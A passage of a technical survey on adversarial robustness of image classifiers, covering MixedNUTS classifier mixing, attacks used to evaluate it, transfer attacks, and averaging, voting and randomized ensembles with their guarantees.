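1. Run the robust classifier on clean pictures and save the normalised logits of those it gets wrong.
2. Attack about 1,000 pictures and save the normalised logits of those it still gets right.
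3. Try eight values each for s, p and c, which makes 512 combinations. For each one, transform the saved logits and compute the margins.
4. Find the margin q that a share β of the correct answers under attack reach or exceed.
5. Count the share of clean mistakes with a margin of at least q, and keep the combination with the lowest share.
6. Set α = 1/(1 + q), which makes the threshold (1 − α)/α equal to q.

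The algorithm doesn't have to search for α because, in the best solution, exactly a share β of the successes always pass the threshold. If more passed, lowering α a little would raise the threshold and allow more clean mistakes to be corrected.

The attack in step 2 is a modified AutoAttack. The usual version does not save the altered picture when the model withstands the attack, but the algorithm needs those pictures. The modified version runs only the two PGD attacks and keeps the alteration that produced the smallest margin. Bai and colleagues left out the other two attacks because they are much slower and rarely succeed where PGD has failed.

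On one Nvidia RTX-8000 graphics card, attacking 1,000 pictures took about one hour for CIFAR-100 (3,752 seconds) and three hours for ImageNet (10,172 seconds). Searching all 512 combinations took less than ten seconds on a laptop. Repeating the CIFAR-100 attack for every combination would have taken about three weeks. To change the balance between accuracy and robustness later, a user only has to choose a new β and repeat the search on the saved logits.

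The search produced these settings:

| Dataset | s | c | p | α | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 0.0235 | −0.286 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The standard classifier can change many of the robust classifier's low-confidence predictions, even though α gives it little weight (only 1.4% on CIFAR-100). The transformation makes those predictions almost evenly balanced between classes, so a small contribution is enough to change them.

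The transformation's settings matter. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a plain mix had 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% accuracy under attack. Passing the robust logits through GELU alone raised these only to 77.9% and 40.4%, while the full transformation raised them to 82.8% and 41.6%.

GELU seems to contribute little. When Bai and colleagues removed it and searched again, the share of clean mistakes that could not be corrected rose only from 50.0% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 67.1% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They kept GELU mainly because the search without it chose powers of about 9 to 10 instead of about 4, which can produce numbers too large for stable computation.

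### Assumptions and where they slip

The search never tests the mix itself. It relies on several assumptions to predict how the mix will behave from the robust classifier's margins.

MixedNUTS assumes that the standard classifier is right on every clean picture that the robust one gets right. If it isn't, mixing can make the robust classifier's correct answer wrong when its margin is small, and the search does not count these errors. Bai and colleagues expect such pictures to be very rare, because mixing only makes sense when the standard classifier is much more accurate on clean pictures.

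The search also assumes that the transformation never changes the robust classifier's answer. GELU can violate this assumption because it reaches its minimum at an input of about −0.75 and rises again for inputs below that. In the worked example, it swapped the order of B and C in the large-margin case, which did no harm because both were far behind A. The winning class could change, however, if its logit fell below zero after adding c. In practice this almost never happens. The transformation lowered the robust classifier's clean accuracy from 93.27% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and did not change it on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

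A further assumption is that the robust classifier's margin on a clean mistake is unrelated to whether the standard classifier is right. This is doubtful, since a blurred or ambiguous image could make the robust classifier unsure and the standard one wrong. The standard classifier would then be least useful where its output has the most influence. Bai and colleagues propose counting only the mistakes on images that the standard classifier gets right, but the settings would then depend on the choice of standard classifier.

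The proof behind the search also assumes that the mix can correct every small-margin mistake when the standard classifier is right. The margin is the top class's lead over the runner-up, but the right class may be further behind. If the robust classifier gives three classes 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the third is correct, the margin is 0.05 but the standard classifier has to overcome a lead of 0.45. The search therefore somewhat overestimates how many mistakes the mix can correct.

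A rough calculation suggests that these errors are small overall, at least on CIFAR-100. The standard classifier is right on 91.38% of clean pictures and the robust one on 75.22%. If the first assumption holds, the standard classifier is right and the robust one wrong on 16.16% of clean pictures. The search predicts that half of these mistakes can be corrected, which would add about 8.1 points of clean accuracy. The measured gain was 7.86 points.

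The attack is a more serious approximation. Step 2 searches for the smallest margins before the shift, GELU, power and scaling are applied, but a real attacker would target the finished classifier. Bai and colleagues tested the difference on CIFAR-100 by attacking the transformed model and recalculating the result with the same s, p and c. The share of clean mistakes beyond correction rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, because the new attack found smaller margins and keeping 98.5% of the robust successes would therefore require a lower threshold.

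They conclude that the algorithm still works despite this gap, and results from the finished mixes largely support that conclusion. The mixes kept 98.1% of the robust classifier's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 98.0% on CIFAR-100 and 98.2% on ImageNet. All three missed their targets of 98.5%, 98.5% and 99%, but by less than one percentage point. The misses were probably small because few correct answers under attack have margins close to the threshold, while many clean mistakes do. A small error in the threshold therefore changes the predicted clean accuracy much more than the robustness. Anyone who needs a guaranteed level of robustness should still test the finished mix under attack rather than rely on β.

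### Fewer pictures and borrowed settings

The attack takes up most of the search time, so using fewer images makes the search much faster. Bai and colleagues compared three sample sizes on CIFAR-100. The last column gives an estimate of how many correct answers under attack fall below the threshold when β is 98.5%.

| Pictures used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Answers below the threshold |
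|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.8% | 41.6% | about 6 |
| 300 | 83.0% | 41.5% | about 2 |
| 100 | 85.1% | 39.5% | fewer than 1 |

Using 300 pictures worked as well as using 1,000. With 100, the mix became more accurate but less robust. The last column suggests that this is because the robust classifier withstands the attack on only about 43 of the 100 pictures, and such a small sample may contain none of the rare successes with very small margins. The search then sets the threshold too high, which gives the standard classifier too much influence. Even with 1,000 pictures, only about six determine α.

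Bai and colleagues took these pictures from the same sets they used to report the final results, so they checked whether the settings had overfitted. On both CIFAR datasets, the mix did slightly better under attack on pictures the search had not used. On ImageNet it did worse, with 57.93% accuracy on unused pictures and 60.80% on those the search had used. They attribute this to the small number of pictures per class, but a difference of that size could also be chance.

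The search needs the robust classifier's gradients for its attack. If they are unavailable, one can use a gradient-free attack or reuse the settings from a similar model. To support the second option, Bai and colleagues ran the search on three robust CIFAR-10 models. It returned s = 5.0 and c = −1.1 for all three, with p = 4.0 for two of them and 2.71 for the third.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. On CIFAR-10, the search allowed s to go no higher than 5, c no lower than −1.1 and p no higher than 4, so all the chosen values except one p of 2.71 lie at the edge of the grid. The best settings for each model may lie outside the grid and differ from one another. Bai and colleagues also compared only the settings and did not measure how well a mix performs with borrowed ones. Settings don't transfer between datasets, since the best s was more than 200 times as large for CIFAR-10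 as for ImageNet. This is partly because the maximum size of a normalised logit depends on the number of classes. It cannot exceed 3 with ten classes, but it can reach almost 16 with the 250 classes used for ImageNet.

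## Mixed classifiers compared with robustly trained models

On three standard datasets, MixedNUTS classified more clean images correctly than the robust classifier it contains, but slightly fewer attacked images. For each dataset, Bai and colleagues mixed the most robust model on RobustBench at the time with a standard classifier trained on extra data. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

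| Dataset | Robust classifier alone | MixedNUTS | Standard classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 98.50 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 91.38 / 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 86.18 / 0.00 |

The paper's abstract quotes the CIFAR-100 result, by far the best of the three. On that dataset, the mixed classifier gained about nine points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it lost. It gained 2.4 points for each point lost on ImageNet and only 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Robust models lose the most clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a standard classifier has more of their mistakes to correct there.

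Bai and colleagues also say that the relative fall in clean errors was 6 to 21 times the relative rise in errors under attack. This is true of the two CIFAR datasets but not of ImageNet, where clean errors fell by 12.14% and errors under attack rose by 2.62%, a ratio of 4.6.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose they alter a certain share of the pictures and every mistake costs the same. From the table, one can work out when the mix gets more pictures right overall than either of its members:

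| Dataset | Mix beats the standard classifier when attackers alter | Mix beats the robust classifier when attackers alter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | more than 5% of pictures | fewer than 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | more than 17% | fewer than 90% |
| ImageNet | more than 7% | fewer than 71% |

A service that attackers almost never target would therefore make fewer mistakes with the standard classifier alone. Using the mix there is justified only if mistakes under attack do more harm than other mistakes, which is often true because attackers choose pictures where a mistake benefits them.

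### The comparison with TRADES

The table compares single points, but both mixing and TRADES can trade accuracy for robustness along a curve. Bai and colleagues traced the TRADES curve on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four WideResNet-34-10 networks, trained with loss weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6. They built their mixes from two of these networks, the ones with weights 0 and 6. They traced the MixedNUTS curve by varying the share of the robust classifier's successes that the search had to keep. Both MixedNUTS and a plain mix gave a clearly better trade-off than TRADES, and MixedNUTS gave the best.

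A mix contains two networks, though, so it might have performed better only because it was bigger. To check this, Bai and colleagues also trained the larger TRADES network mentioned earlier. It has about as many parameters and operations as the mix but did no better than the original.

That baseline was probably not well tuned, because it kept the smaller network's training settings, but better tuning might not have helped much. By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, doubling a network of 46 million parameters, about the size of this one, raises robust accuracy by only about one percentage point. That is ten of the 1,000 pictures, too few to notice. The formula describes networks trained on millions of synthetic images, so it is only a rough guide here.

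The lack of extra data is a bigger problem for the comparison. As shown earlier, TRADES does much better on both measures when trained with synthetic images. The curves also include no TRADES network with a weight between 0.3 and 6, so they don't cover much of the useful range. They do show that mixing two older TRADES networks works better than retraining them at other weights. The main results are better evidence about current methods because they compare the mix with the strongest robust models of its time.

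### What a mix costs to run

A mixed classifier has to run two networks. Mixing adds almost no computation, so the total is about the sum of the two networks' computation. The table gives these amounts in billions of arithmetic operations per picture.

| Dataset | Standard | Robust | MixedNUTS | Increase over robust | Multiple of standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.0 | 121.0 | 151.0 | 25% | 5.0 |
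| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 77.6 | 107.6 | 39% | 3.6 |
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 68.1 | 136.9 | 101% | 2.0 |

Bai and colleagues highlight an increase in computation "as low as 24.79%", which is the figure for CIFAR-10. It is low because the robust network there needs four times as many operations as the standard one. On ImageNet the two networks need about the same number of operations, so computation doubles. The number of parameters and the memory needed roughly double on all three datasets.

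A company that runs a standard classifier today would look at the last column instead. Its computation would rise by a factor of two to five, though much of that increase would come from running any robust model. Neither network uses the other's output, so the two can run in parallel on separate hardware, which limits the delay.

By the margin lemma, the standard classifier cannot change the answer when the robust classifier's margin on a picture is above the threshold. Running the robust classifier first and skipping the standard one in those cases would further reduce computation without changing any prediction. This would save at most a fifth of the operations on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, and pictures that still need both networks would take longer.

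### Attacking a classifier that only votes

MixedNUTS is awkward to test because the standard classifier contributes only a vote for its top class. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes that vote, so the vote's gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The gradient therefore gives an attack no information about how to fool the standard classifier, even though that classifier is easy to fool. The transformation of the robust classifier's logits causes a milder version of the same problem because it uses GELU, which is nearly flat for some inputs and lets little gradient through.

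Bai and colleagues got round this with a differentiable stand-in for the mix:

log( (1 − a) · g(x) + a · [ 0.9 · h(x) + 0.1 · h_M(x) ] )

Here g(x) is the standard classifier's ordinary probabilities, h(x) is the robust classifier's original probabilities, and h_M(x) is its probabilities after the transformation. The mixing weight a comes from running the usual search with the transformation switched off. Each step of an attack then goes like this:

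1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the stand-in.
2. Use it to alter the picture.
3. Run the real MixedNUTS classifier on the altered picture, and count a success if the answer is wrong.

The standard classifier ranks the same class first in the stand-in and in the real mix, so a change to the input that fools it in one also fools it in the other. Every attack in AutoAttack used the stand-in's gradients except Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

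The gradient attacks were weaker when Bai and colleagues removed the original probabilities h(x) from the stand-in and sent the whole robust gradient through the transformation. The CIFAR-100 mix then scored 42.97% instead of 41.80%, and Square Attack fooled it on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the full stand-in, Square Attack found no such images.

An error of 1.17 points is larger than the mix's entire reported loss of robustness on CIFAR-100, which is 0.87 points. With the weaker test, MixedNUTS would have looked slightly more robust than its own robust member, which should raise suspicion when the other member is so fragile. AutoAttack probably wouldn't have issued its automatic warning, because 12 pictures out of 10,000 are 0.12 points, below the 0.2-point threshold.

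Bai and colleagues also tried a second version of the attack, which computes the loss from the real mix's outputs and takes only the gradient from the stand-in. They used this version for their RobustBench submission because it works with unmodified AutoAttack code. It was slightly weaker, leaving accuracies of 70.08%, 41.91% and 58.62% on the three datasets, so the main results use the lower figures from the first version. The close agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both versions rely on the same stand-in and would share any weakness in it. The same researchers also designed both the attacks and the defence.

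### Transferred attacks

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran black-box attacks on nine robust models, including the ImageNet version of MixedNUTS, using 5,000 images. Most were transfer attacks, in which the attacker alters an image to fool their own model, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. The surrogate was a WideResNet with no defence.

The table shows the share of predictions that changed under one such attack, a version of PGD with momentum. Swin-L is the robust classifier in the mixed classifier. The ResNet-18 is much weaker, with 25.32% accuracy under AutoAttack.

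| Target | Budget 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 2.03% | 3.46% | 6.23% |
| Swin-L alone | 0.56% | 1.25% | 3.43% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 1.28% | 4.08% | 12.40% |

All ten transfer attacks that Djilani and colleagues list for these models succeeded more often against MixedNUTS than against Swin-L at every budget. At a budget of 4/255, eight of the ten also succeeded more often against MixedNUTS than against the ResNet-18, but at 16/255 all ten succeeded more often against the ResNet-18.

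Djilani and colleagues blame the standard classifier in the mix, because it resembles the undefended surrogates that attackers usually use. This fits how mixing works, since a fooled standard classifier can overturn the robust classifier's low-margin predictions.

The practical damage is slight at the usual budget of 4/255. These figures count changed predictions, and MixedNUTS starts with 2.56 points more clean accuracy than Swin-L. For every attack, the share of predictions changed was at most 1.9 points higher for MixedNUTS than for Swin-L, so MixedNUTS probably still classified more of the attacked images correctly. At 16/255, this gap exceeded 2.56 points for eight of the ten attacks.

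Attackers can also choose better surrogates. One attack that combines several surrogates with feedback from the target succeeded against Swin-L 1.26% of the time when the surrogates were all ordinary models, and 12.55% of the time when they included robust ones. An attacker who suspected that the target mixed ordinary and robust models could use surrogates of both kinds.

A mixed classifier can also be combined with a further defence. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) sharpened pictures slightly before any attack. Across four robust models, including MixedNUTS, this cut the average success rate of transferred attacks from 12.1% to 10.3%. The defender has to handle the picture before the attacker does, which rules out many uses.

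### Adaptive smoothing

MixedNUTS uses the same mixing weight α for every picture. Adaptive smoothing, the earlier method by Bai, Anderson and colleagues, trains a third network to set α for each picture. Ideally, this mixing network gives the standard classifier more weight on clean pictures and the robust classifier more weight on attacked ones.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues adapted the mixing network from an attack detector, a network trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. An attacker who knows about a detector can look for a change that fools both it and the classifier. Earlier work found that a detector resists the kinds of attack it trained on, but not necessarily others. They therefore trained the mixing network on a range of attacks, including a version of AutoAttack designed for the whole system. They report that it recognises AutoAttack's pictures at a high rate, but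 say it is unclear how varied the training attacks need to be.

On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS used the same two classifiers, so their results are directly comparable:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier alone | 75.22% | 42.67% | 77.6 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 107.6 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 117.3 |

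Adaptive smoothing gained almost ten points of clean accuracy but lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy, more than four times as much as MixedNUTS lost. If all mistakes count equally, adaptive smoothing is more accurate overall than MixedNUTS when attackers alter fewer than about 41% of the images.

But MixedNUTS can also be tuned to favour clean accuracy. With the settings from the 100-picture search described earlier, it reached 85.1% clean and 39.5% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 pictures. That roughly matches adaptive smoothing, but MixedNUTS doesn't need the trained mixing network, which adds 68 million parameters and 9% more operations. The sample is too small to say which method is better. Bai and colleagues suggest combining MixedNUTS with a mixing network to improve results further.

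On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS has almost the same clean accuracy and 1.65 points higher robust accuracy, but it used a different and heavier robust classifier, which may account for some of the gain.

Adaptive smoothing did better on OODRobustBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar attacks, where it beat its own robust classifier. Bai, Anderson and colleagues report that it had the best score among many models. Higher clean accuracy may also explain part of the gain, since a model that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them and still match another model's score.

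Under the transfer attacks on ImageNet, by contrast, the mix was more vulnerable than its robust member. Both findings can be right because they concern different mixes and attacks. A mix may do better against changes that neither member was built to resist, but worse against changes designed to fool models like its standard member.

### MeanSparse and the current leaderboard

MeanSparse, the operator that briefly held the highest CIFAR-10 score, also improves a trained network without retraining it. It computes each feature's average value over the training data. When an image produces a value close to that average, MeanSparse replaces the value with the average. This removes an attacker's small changes to the feature, while values far from the average stay the same.

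It does the opposite of MixedNUTS, raising robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy almost the same. The table compares both methods with the strongest single models covered so far, listing clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second.

| Dataset | MixedNUTS | MeanSparse | Strong trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 93.6 / 75.28 | 93.68 / 73.71 (Bartoldson and colleagues) |
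| CIFAR-100 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 75.13 / 44.78 | 75.22 / 42.67 (WideResNet-70-16) |
| ImageNet | 81.48 / 58.50 | 78.80 / 62.12 | 83.9 / 71.0 (AdvXL) |

MeanSparse's gains are doubtful, because an operator that discards small changes also blocks the gradients that attacks follow. The stronger attack described earlier lowered its CIFAR-10 score below that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Its clean accuracy suggests that MeanSparse was added to that same network, so the whole gain may have come from weak testing. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first by its AutoAttack score. But RobustBench, which also counts stronger attacks, still listed the unmodified WideResNet first in April 2026, so a stronger attack has probably eliminated the gain there too.

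Mixed classifiers have the highest clean accuracy on all three main lists, although Bunzel's text partly obscures this. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap to the best standard model, but that gap corresponds to a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which is the figure for adaptive smoothing; MixedNUTS has 95.19%. On ImageNet, Bunzel credits a robustly trained ConvNeXt with the smallest gap, but that gap corresponds to 81.48%, which is the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS. On CIFAR-100, as noted earlier, adaptive smoothing has the smallest gap.

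A high RobustBench ranking means less than it used to because, according to Bunzel, the newest model on it dates from 2024. Rankings also depend on the size of the attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked ten ImageNet models and found that every one moved by at least two places when the ℓ∞ budget varied. MixedNUTS chooses its settings using attacks at a single budget, so its balance between accuracy and robustness could differ at another.

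On ImageNet, the robustly trained AdvXL is 2.4 points more accurate than MixedNUTS on clean images and 12.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack, but its adversarial training used more than a billion images. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' model is four points more robust than MixedNUTS but 1.5 points less accurate on clean images. That model could also be used as the robust half of a new mix. If the new mix changed the two error rates in the same proportions as the CIFAR-10 mix above, it would reach about 95.5% clean and 72.5% robust accuracy, but the real figures would depend on the new model's margins.

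## Averaging, voting and random choice among several models

Unlike a mixed classifier, which joins one accurate model to one robust model, an ensemble combines several models that do the same job, usually with equal weights. Averaging their outputs is an old way to improve accuracy, because the models' mistakes partly cancel out. It could also help under attack if an alteration that fools one model fails on the others.

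There are three common ways to turn several outputs into one answer:

- Averaging runs every model and picks the class with the highest average probability or logit.
- Majority voting runs every model and picks the class that most of them rank first.
- Random choice draws one model for each query and uses only its answer.

Suppose three models have to decide whether an attacked picture of a cat shows a cat or a dog. The table gives two cases.

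| Probability of "cat" from each model | Average | Majority vote | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.40, wrong | 2 to 1, correct | correct 2 times in 3 |
| 0.95, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.60, correct | 1 to 2, wrong | correct 1 time in 3 |

With averaging, one very confident model can outweigh two with low confidence, which hurts in the top row and helps in the bottom row. Voting ignores confidence. Random choice runs only one model per query, and its robust accuracy is an average over the possible draws.

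### Why several standard models give little robustness

Adversarial examples often transfer between standard networks. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) altered CIFAR-10 images to fool two standard networks and tried them on other models. A single standard network classified 26% of the altered images correctly, an average of two standard networks classified 22% correctly, and an average of four 24%, so averaging gave no protection.

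A white-box attacker can use PGD directly on the average of several networks, without relying on transfer, because the average has a gradient. The table shows the results when Grefenstette and colleagues ran this attack with a budget of 8/255. They did not report all the figures for the separately trained pair.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 500-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 95% | 9% | 4% |
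| Average of two standard networks | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One larger adversarially trained network | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Average of two, adversarially trained separately | – | – | 47% |
| Average of two, adversarially trained together | 87% | 52% | 52% |

The pair of standard networks looked almost as robust as an adversarially trained one after 20 attack steps, but had almost no robustness left after 500. Averaging had slowed the attack without making the model robust, so testing with a short attack can greatly overestimate an ensemble's robustness.

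Voting has the same weakness. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a system for classifying handwritten digits. It combined one generalist classifier, trained to recognize all ten digits, with 20 specialists, each trained to recognize only some of them. If the generalist and every specialist that covered a digit agreed on it, the system gave that answer. Otherwise it took a majority vote and treated low agreement as a sign of an attack.

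The attack added up the losses of all the classifiers that could output the attacker's chosen wrong digit, and searched for a small change to the picture that lowered the total. It succeeded on every picture, and all the relevant classifiers agreed on the wrong digit. On average, the change was 81% larger in the ℓ2 norm than the change needed to fool a single classifier.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, rejecting a picture if any of the three flagged it. Pictures made to fool one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Although transfer was far from complete, the combination gave little protection against an attacker who targeted all three together. Evading them took an average ℓ2 change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network. Both are far below the usual budget of 0.5.

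These experiments used about 100 pictures per dataset and measured the size of the change an attacker needed, instead of robust accuracy at a fixed budget. They also show that combining defences helped a little, since the changes had to be 60% to 81% larger. Later work tried bigger collections, such as *ATHENA* (2020), which uses rules such as a majority vote to combine many classifiers, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way. But adding classifiers doesn't remove the basic problem, because an attacker can include them in the loss too.

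### Combining models that are already robust

Grefenstette and colleagues averaged two separately trained robust networks and got 47% accuracy under the long attack. This was three points more than one such network, but no better than a single network with about as many parameters as the pair. Training the two together, by attacking their average at each step and then updating both, raised accuracy to 52%. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from training the ensemble adversarially as if it were one model.

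The members of such an ensemble are not useful models on their own. In an ensemble of four, the individual networks had 49% to 79% clean accuracy and 24% to 44% accuracy under attack. Together they reached 87.6% clean accuracy and 49.7% under attack. Joint training in effect produces one large network with four branches, so it loses the advantage of starting from finished models.

Averaging the outputs of already trained robust models brings a modest gain. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, Saligrama and Leclerc (2020) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. The perturbation budget was an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

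| Networks averaged | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 68.7% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 72.5% |
| 8 | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| 16 | 89.2% | 73.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the first four networks. Saligrama and Leclerc made better use of the extra networks by training each one against weaker attacks, so that it lost less clean accuracy. Eight networks trained against attacks of size 0.22 had 94.0% clean accuracy and 68.8% accuracy under attacks of size 0.5. A single network trained at 0.5 was equally robust but had only 88.3% clean accuracy. The gain of almost six points requires running eight networks on every picture. They tested with PGD, not AutoAttack, and the gain might be smaller under a stronger test because attacks with few steps can fail against ensembles.

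Shared weaknesses among robust models may partly explain why the gains are small. In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa measured how well attacks transfer between standard and robust ImageNet models. They made the attacks on small models of four architectures and tried them on larger models of eight architectures, with a standard and a robust version of each. The table shows the larger models' average accuracy on 2,000 altered pictures.

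| Attack made on | Standard targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made on robust models did more damage to both kinds of target, and they did the most damage to other robust models. The 35-point difference in the right-hand column can't be explained by robust models' tendency to have lower clean accuracy, because the targets in that column are the same. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on robust networks sometimes change what a picture appears to show, since such a change should fool most good classifiers.

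This study allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, and its robust models came from "free" adversarial training, which takes less compute than the standard version. Attacks might transfer much less well between stronger models at 4/255. Still, the result agrees with the earlier black-box tests on Swin-L, where adding robust surrogates made an attack much more successful.

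### Why the usual attack overrates random choice

Random choice looks attractive because the attacker has to alter the picture without knowing which model will classify it. An earlier method, boosted adversarial training, chose at random between two networks, one adversarially trained in the normal way and the other trained on attacks against the first. In tests, the pair seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

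In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this gain came from a flaw in the attack. The usual attack on a random ensemble is a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the members' average loss, but maximizing that loss doesn't necessarily fool as many members as possible.

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, both starting at 0, and the attack has an ℓ2 budget of 1. Model A fails when the first value reaches 0.8, and model B fails when the second does. If the models are equally likely to be drawn, the average loss rises fastest along the diagonal. The attack therefore ends at about (0.71, 0.71), where both models are still right, and the ensemble appears to be 100% accurate. Changing only the first value would reach (1, 0) and make model A fail, which would halve the accuracy. If the two gradients point in opposite directions,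 they can cancel out, and the attack doesn't move.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear models, each step of the usual attack is equivalent to a PGD step against a linear classifier that may not be in the ensemble. More searching doesn't fix this. Ten random restarts raised the measured accuracy of a pair of CIFAR-10 models from 61.1% to 63.0%, because the restarts found images that had a higher average loss but fooled fewer members.

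Their own attack, ARC, handles the members one at a time:

1. Estimate the smallest change that would make this member give a wrong answer.
2. Adjust the current alteration in that direction, and scale it to fit within the budget.
3. Keep the adjustment only if it does not raise the ensemble's expected accuracy.
4. Move on to the next member, and repeat the whole cycle several times.

For linear models that all classify the original picture correctly, ARC provably finds an alteration that fools at least one model whenever such an alteration exists. The next table shows the results for pairs of models made by boosted adversarial training. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

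| Dataset | Random pair, usual attack | Random pair, ARC | Robust member alone, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 66.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.1% | 40.7% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet | 35.9% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

The second member of each pair had 0% accuracy under ARC. On three of the four datasets, the defender would have done better by always using the robust member.

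The CIFAR-10 score of 61.1% should have looked suspicious even without a new attack. The ensemble used its robust member for about 90% of queries, and ordinary PGD against that member reduced its accuracy to 45.7%. Even if the other network classified every attacked image correctly, the ensemble would score at most about 51% under this attack. Attacking only the robust member was therefore more effective than the attack designed for both, which was also the warning sign in the mixture of experts described earlier.

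### What each rule can guarantee

Random choice does have one guarantee that the other rules lack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a random ensemble is never less robust than its least robust member. Let α_i be the probability of drawing model i, and let e_i be 1 if model i gets the altered picture wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For any picture:

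max over δ of Σ α_i · e_i(x + δ) ≤ Σ α_i · [ max over δ of e_i(x + δ) ]

On the left, the attacker has to choose one alteration for the whole ensemble, while on the right the attacker may choose a different one for each model, which does at least as much damage. Averaging over all pictures shows that the ensemble's error rate under attack is at most the weighted average of its members' error rates, and so at most the worst member's. If two members have error rates of 50% and 60% and are equally likely to be drawn, the ensemble's error rate cannot exceed 55%.

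Averaging logits has no such limit, because it combines the models' scores before any decision is made. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two classes, two models and two images. The table shows the logit of the correct class; the logit of the wrong class is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Picture | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

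Each model is right on one picture, but the average is wrong on both. If the pictures are equally common, each model and random choice have 50% accuracy, while the average has 0%. These mistakes occur without any attack, so this is a general weakness of averaging. Averaging the probabilities also fails, because it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.44 on each picture. Majority voting can fail too. If each of three models is right on a different one of three pictures, the correct class loses every vote by two to one.

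Saligrama and Leclerc argue that combining robust models can only improve accuracy under attack, but their proof is about the loss. In the example above, averaging the logits lowers the average loss from 3.06 to 2.13 but reduces accuracy from 50% to zero. Dbouk and Shanbhag say their own result doesn't mean that averaging is inherently more vulnerable, and averages of real robust networks did improve in the experiments above.

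Being no worse than the worst member is a weak guarantee, so one also wants to know when random choice beats the best member. For two models, it depends on the pictures where an attacker can fool either model but not both with the same alteration. Call the share of such pictures P. Drawing each model half the time gives an error rate of:

( error of A + error of B − P ) / 2

An even random choice between two models beats the better model only if P is larger than the difference between their error rates. With error rates of 50% and 56%, a P of 10% gives 48%, which is better than either model, but a P of 4% gives 51%, which is worse than using the better model alone. For two models, the best choice is always either an even split or a single model. Random choice is therefore hard to justify when one model is much more robust than the other, and attacks that transfer between models keep P small.

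Models with similar robustness meet the condition more easily. Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random from separately trained robust networks and tested them with a version of ARC. On CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18 networks had 51.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.7% for a single network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.7% and 24.2%. Their own method, BARRE, trains each new member on attacks against the current ensemble. It added 0.2 to 1.8 points over separate training across three architectures and two datasets, so most of the gain came from combining finished models.

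These gains required no more computation per query than a single network, though the server has to store all the models. The gains depend on the attacker getting only one try. An altered picture that fools one of four equally likely models succeeds a quarter of the time, but if the attacker submits it ten times, it will succeed at least once about 94% of the time. RobustBench excludes models with random outputs, so its leaderboard has no score for this method.

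### Training members to differ

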